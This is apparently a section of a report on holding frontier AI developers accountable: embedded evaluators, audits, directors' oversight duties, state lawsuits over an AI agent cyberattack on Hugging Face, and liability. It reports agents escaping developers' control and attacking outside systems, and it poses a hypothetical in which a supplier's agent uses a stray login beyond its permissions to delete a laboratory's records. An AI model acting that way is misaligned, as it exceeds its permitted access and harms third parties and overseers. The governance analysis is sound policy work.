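In informal polls, employees using the company's latest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

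Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks it should. METR did its best within the terms it had by publishing a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and by disclosing that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Such a table makes a redacted report much more useful because it shows readers that evidence is missing.

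METR's central estimate matches the doubling in speed described by the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The threshold also requires that further acceleration seem likely. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. But if the true speed-up is 1.3 times, Anthropic is still well short of the threshold.

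METR can publish its estimate, but under the framework Anthropic decides how to respond to it. McCandlish promised a company report on how far Anthropic was meeting its policy, along with new safety measures. That promise is some evidence of influence, though Anthropic may have planned the report anyway.

The evaluators' other findings led to smaller changes. OpenAI said it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, though they expected this restriction to be loosened in later work. These accounts describe repairs and a promised report, but no case in which an embedded evaluator's finding stopped a training run or a release.

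### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Both are close enough to the work to notice problems before they appear in a published account, but the two have very different powers.

US bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and can question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop and remove the managers responsible. METR needs Anthropic's agreement to get access and can't order the company to do anything. However, METR can warn the public, whereas bank examiners must keep most of their findings confidential. A warning is a poor substitute for an order when a release is hours away, but it may work better against a company about to ask investors or customers for their trust.

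Regulators may not use the legal powers they have, as Credit Suisse's regulator showed. Examiners who spend years in one bank may come to see its risks as its managers do, particularly if they hope to work in banking later. Embedded evaluators risk the same kind of capture, because they share offices with the people they assess and may come to admire them or want to join them. Bank supervisors can rotate their staff between banks. METR could likewise rotate its evaluators between developers, ban them from taking jobs with a company they have recently assessed, and have colleagues who never worked on site review their conclusions.

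Banking supervision also offers some encouragement. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it began as an agreement among banks and became legally binding only later. Anthropic's arrangement could be a similar early step, or it could remain voluntary for as long as the company finds it useful.

### What six people can cover

Large banks have teams of resident examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents it receives through employee-level access, and wants the team to grow as Anthropic's models become more capable. The same objection applies to Apollo's six people at OpenAI, who have only four months.

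AI can read more documents than six people can, but it isn't reliable enough to replace them. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team that uses such agents should first test them on transcripts whose faults it already knows.

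A small team can still learn a lot if it chooses what to examine. Suppose a developer made 60 important safety decisions last year and skipped a required check in six of them. Six evaluators have time to study 15 decisions properly. If they pick at random, they will miss the problem only if all six faulty decisions are among the 45 that they don't study. Their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (45 × 44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 84%

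If the developer picks the 15 decisions, it can offer 15 of the 54 sound ones, and the chance of finding an unsound one falls to zero. Doubling the team wouldn't help. Interviews have the same problem when the developer decides whom the evaluators may meet. A team that picks without warning also influences the decisions it never reads, because staff can't tell which records they will have to defend.

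If only one of the 60 decisions was faulty, however, a random sample of 15 would have a 25% chance of including it. The evaluators could take perhaps ten decisions at random and choose the other five because they were risky, such as the release of the most capable model or an incident that somebody closed within an hour. Krell is right that much would remain unread, so the evaluators should publish how many decisions they studied, how they chose them and which requests the company refused.

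### Audits required by law

Illinois and California have begun to write outside checking into law. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of frontier developers, whether or not their chief executives welcome the scrutiny. California's AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, which makes it easier to find out who offers audits.

A registered auditor may still lack competence or independence. Few people can yet judge whether a frontier model's monitoring works, and most of them have worked for developers, received access from them or hope to do either. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and its approval of Enron's accounts did not protect investors from the company's collapse in 2001. A developer's auditor should not also sell it safety work, and a regulator or an independent board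 committee should choose the auditor.

The auditor's standard is just as important. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework can give a clean report to one that promised very little. Like a yearly internal audit, a yearly outside audit will come too late for most individual releases. It is better suited to checking whether the developer's decision-making process works, for instance by sampling decision records, repeating a shutdown drill and checking whether anyone ignored last year's findings. Embedded evaluators could examine the models the developer is about to use or release, and the auditor could check whether the developer had responded to their warnings.

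## Making organisations and their directors answerable in law

An auditor can report that a developer ignored a warning, but the developer may face no consequence. Accountability has two parts, explaining a decision and bearing a consequence for it, and an organisation can face one without the other. OpenAI's August report explained a lot about the attack on Hugging Face, but publishing it did not oblige the company to pay anyone. A company that settles a lawsuit in secret pays without having to explain what it did. The White House Accord requires explanations to a board committee but attaches no penalty. A lawsuit can produce both, because the company may have to hand over evidence before a judge decides what it owes.

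### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine causes harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. This can happen because nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, or because many people each contributed a little. Tom Beck approved the bank's bad loan, but his manager, the agent's developer and the executive who assigned only one reviewer also contributed, so each can truthfully say that the loan depended on the others' mistakes too.

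The law has already closed much of this gap for organisations. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that build or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though a victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

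Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes draft legislation for a 30-month experiment with companies run by AI. Victims could sue the company itself, but its owners would be protected from liability. Frank Burns, a state legislator, expects this protection to encourage riskier models. Shareholders of ordinary companies have similar protection, but victims can sometimes sue the human managers of those companies personally for carelessness. If an AI-run company had no such managers and little money, its victims would have nobody to pay them, unless the state required the company to hold insurance or reserves.

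### When directors answer for poor oversight

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and must respond to those reports. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders can win a lawsuit by showing that the directors made no real attempt to create such a system or knowingly ignored its warnings.

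Shareholders who sue directors for breach of duty rarely succeed, because they have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders must normally show that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue. They have to show this before they can demand most of the evidence. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the records they can inspect at that stage, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Courts are also reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a breach of duty if the company broke no law.

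A shareholder had a stronger case against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream was linked to a 2015 listeria outbreak in which three people died. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report bad test results to it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer whose board never discussed what its AI agents were doing.

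| Record | What would help the directors | What would help the shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The board discussed the agents' permissions each quarter and asked for changes | A year of minutes never mentions agents |
| Reports | A committee received every serious incident, including embarrassing ones | Managers reported only savings and revenue |
| Warnings | The board heard of an escape on Monday and restricted the agents by Friday | The board heard of three escapes and approved more agents without discussion |

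Directors can be protected from liability if a warning never reaches them. If OpenAI's directors didn't hear about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face, shareholders would struggle to prove that the directors knowingly ignored it. Shareholders would have to challenge the reporting system itself, and OpenAI could reply that it had a safety committee. However, a Delaware court ruled in 2023 that executives owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, so an executive who hears a warning and suppresses it may be easier to sue than the board.

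Even when a claim succeeds, directors may not have to pay it themselves. After two crashes of 737 MAX aircraft, Boeing's directors settled an oversight claim for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about companies that adopt AI in Britain and other common-law countries. It calls litigation over directors' duty to act in the company's best interests "extraordinarily rare", since courts don't want to second-guess commercial decisions. It identifies some exceptions. Suppose an audit finds faults in an AI system after a small trial, and the director who chairs the technology committee hides the findings from colleagues, who then approve a wider roll-out. A court could find that the director acted in bad faith. Directors could also be in breach if they never considered the company's interests,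 or let it use AI unlawfully.

The paper mostly concerns employees whose jobs AI replaces. It argues that directors in Britain are probably safe if the minutes show that they considered employees even superficially, so it looks to corporate governance codes, staff consultation and the threat to a company's reputation for protection. Reputation may restrain a well-known employer, but it does little to protect outsiders who never learn which company's agent harmed them.

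### Who can enforce a public benefit

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its stated benefit. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's opening valuation of about $2 trillion, the lower figure is a tiny part of the company:

$2 million ÷ $2 trillion = 0.0001%

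Many investment funds could therefore sue, but few buy shares to reduce the company's profits. The people the public benefit is meant to help can't sue on that basis unless they own enough shares. Shareholders who do sue will struggle to win, because the board's decision generally stands if it was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not wholly unreasonable. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* similarly says that the board decides how to weigh the different interests and what to report about benefits and harms.

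OpenAI has a charity above the company. State attorneys general can act on the public's behalf when a charity neglects its purpose, and they don't need to own shares to do so. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so its equivalent safeguard is a trust's power to replace directors.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Both agreed not to object, and California's Rob Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In return, OpenAI made commitments about its organisation, including these:

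- The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, sit outside the company's board.
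- OpenAI stays in California and uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose.

The third promise seems to support the narrower account of the committee's power, in which the committee can intervene but its approval is not required before a release.

Paul Christiano's appointment met the deadline for separate directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It also lists directors' personal stakes in OpenAI's business partners. One partner, Cerebras, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and another director held shares in Cerebras at the time. A court gives less deference to directors who may gain personally from their decision, though such stakes don't prove that a deal was bad.

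Neither attorney general has publicly used these promises to force OpenAI to change anything. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served the company with an investigative subpoena, which can compel it to provide information but not to change its conduct. California has sued, but neither of its two claims is for breach of the 2025 agreement.

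### California takes OpenAI to court

Bonta filed the suit against both the foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. It was the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The first claim is unfair competition, partly because OpenAI allegedly misled people about how safely it tested its models. The second is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community. The state argues that the potential harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

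Much depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The signals from May and June support this claim. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. But a hazard known throughout the industry is easier to foresee, which weakens that reply.

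California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be trivial for OpenAI:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state is seeking a court order to change the company's practices. Such an order could matter most, because it could give a judge authority over testing, which no outsider has now. The judge would probably need a technical expert to check whether OpenAI complied. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

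Fifteen states also told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect staff from retaliation and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from advancing its frontier models (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

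California's first claim could make voluntary promises enforceable, because a company that publicly describes controls it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, so the law has to set some minimum duties.

### What the new laws demand of the organisation

Three laws tell frontier developers how to organise themselves as well as how to assess their models.

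| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar large developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Duty on the organisation | Publish and follow a safety framework, with internal governance to carry it out; report on risks from internal use | Publish and follow a similar framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the code adds clear responsibilities for managing risk, enough resources and a healthy risk culture |
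| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcement so far | The state's suit against OpenAI uses older laws for its two claims | Not yet in force | The Commission had no power to fine before August 2026 |

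The code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

The penalties differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes, whereas 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion. A board could treat the American fines as a minor expense, but a published violation might still help shareholders or victims who sue. The violation could also strengthen a *Caremark* claim, because the directors would have overseen a breach of law and not just a bad business risk.

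SB 53 narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. As enacted in 2025, it covered loss of control only if someone died or suffered bodily injury, although another category covered some models that deceive their developers. A model could therefore break into a company's servers without clearly triggering the duty to report.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer that declined would not have been fined but would have gone without the protection. Certification could raise standards at careless companies, but a certified company would have less reason to do more than the certifier required.

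### Whether to regulate the developer as a whole

All these laws move some way towards entity-based regulation, which places duties on the organisation and not just on each model it releases. Goemans and colleagues argue that a company's structure, incentives and culture shape how it handles risk. They suggest internal reporting channels and safety committees, and mention registration or licensing as stricter options. Rules for the organisation can cover decisions made before a model's release and later improvements to its tools.

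Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that companies may respond with empty compliance. A developer could appoint a committee, write a policy and file every report while its managers ignored all three. Regulators can make this harder by testing how the organisation behaves, for instance by staging an alert at night and timing the response.

Large companies can also bear the cost of compliance more easily. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but only 0.03% from one earning $68 billion. A revenue threshold spares small firms this burden, but it also exempts a laboratory with no sales, even if it has dangerous models and billions from investors. A threshold based on spending on AI research would cover that laboratory.

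Rules for developers do not cover many of the organisations that deploy agents. Goemans and colleagues note that responsibility is hard to assign when models are openly available or many organisations share the work. They add that companies building systems on other firms' models already have duties under product liability, data protection and other laws. Entity-based regulation therefore makes most sense for the few companies whose internal decisions can endanger the public, with ordinary liability law covering the thousands that use their products.

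### How liability and insurance change a board's decision

Liability makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else. Suppose a safety control costs $4 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $200 million accident from 5% to 2%. On average, it prevents more harm than it costs:

(5% − 2%) × $200 million = $6 million a year

A board interested only in profit may refuse to buy a safety control that would prevent $6 million of harm to others a year. If victims can prove the company's negligence only half the time, the control saves the company $3 million a year in damages, which is less than the control costs. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove negligence, so the saving rises towards $6 million and the board buys the control.

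Insurance can strengthen or weaken this incentive. If the insurer pays every claim and charges the same premium whatever the company does, the company saves nothing by preventing accidents. If the insurer takes $5 million off the annual premium of companies that have the control, a company that buys it comes out $1 million a year ahead after paying for it. Directors may also respond more readily to a bill they know they will face next year than to a small chance of disaster.

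Insurers set prices from past losses, but they have little experience of general-purpose AI agents. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers on the same day, which makes the risk hard to spread. In 2025, some US insurers sought permission to exclude AI from business policies. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so liability can't fully deter a catastrophe of that size, and the law has to prevent it instead.

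### A supplier's agent deletes a laboratory's records

Suppose a hospital supplier in California uses an AI agent to match its deliveries with hospitals' orders. The agent runs on a vendor's software, which is built on a frontier developer's model. The agent finds a stray login in a hospital's stock system, uses it to enter an independent laboratory's database, and deletes 12,000 records as duplicates. The records were actually results of repeat tests, and the laboratory spends $1 million reconstructing them.

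| Who might be liable | The case against them | Evidence it would need | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | It gave the agent too much access or failed to watch it | The agent's permissions and logs, and earlier incidents | Nobody could have foreseen this |
| Software vendor | Its product lacked reasonable limits | Design documents, tests and other customers' complaints | The supplier switched the limits off |
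| Model developer | It knew the model used stray logins and gave no warning | Internal test results and what it told customers | The vendor's software gave the model access |
| Hospital | It left the login where a supplier could find it | Access records and security audits | The agent had no permission to use it |
| Supplier's directors | They knowingly ignored warnings about the agent | Board minutes and reports | They never received the warnings |

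The laboratory can't bring the *Caremark* claim against the directors, because that claim belongs to the supplier and its shareholders. If the laboratory sues the supplier, the supplier can't argue that the agent acted by itself, because AB 316 rules out that defence, but the laboratory must still prove that the supplier was careless and that this caused the loss. American negligence law also often denies compensation for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If the laboratory has a contract with the hospital that covers data security, it may be easier to sue the hospital for breach of contract.

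Hacking law fits even less well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but it generally requires that someone accessed a computer knowingly or intentionally. Here the agent chose to enter the database without anyone at the supplier knowing. The responsibility gap therefore remains wherever a law depends on what someone intended.

The laboratory's lawyers should immediately ask all four organisations to preserve their records, as the 15 states did with OpenAI. If the vendor deletes logs after 30 days, complaining too late could destroy the case. A register entry like the one for the bank's agent would be useful, although it might help the supplier's opponents as much as the supplier.

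Suppose a court values the laboratory's loss at $1 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the supplier, 25% to the hospital, 15% to the vendor and 10% to the laboratory for keeping no backup. The laboratory could recover $900,000. If the vendor is bankrupt and each defendant owes only its own share, that falls to $750,000.

A patient whose treatment was delayed by a missing test would have a different claim. Because the injury would be physical, the patient would avoid the problem of purely financial loss, but would have to show that the delay made the illness worse. In the European Union, new rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 would let the patient claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence. The laboratory couldn't use those rules, because they exclude data used for professional purposes.

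The supplier's insurer might offer the laboratory $800,000 to settle and keep quiet before anyone hands over internal documents. The laboratory would probably be sensible to accept. But the supplier's other customers might then never learn that their agents could do the same thing, unless a regulator had the power to demand an explanation.
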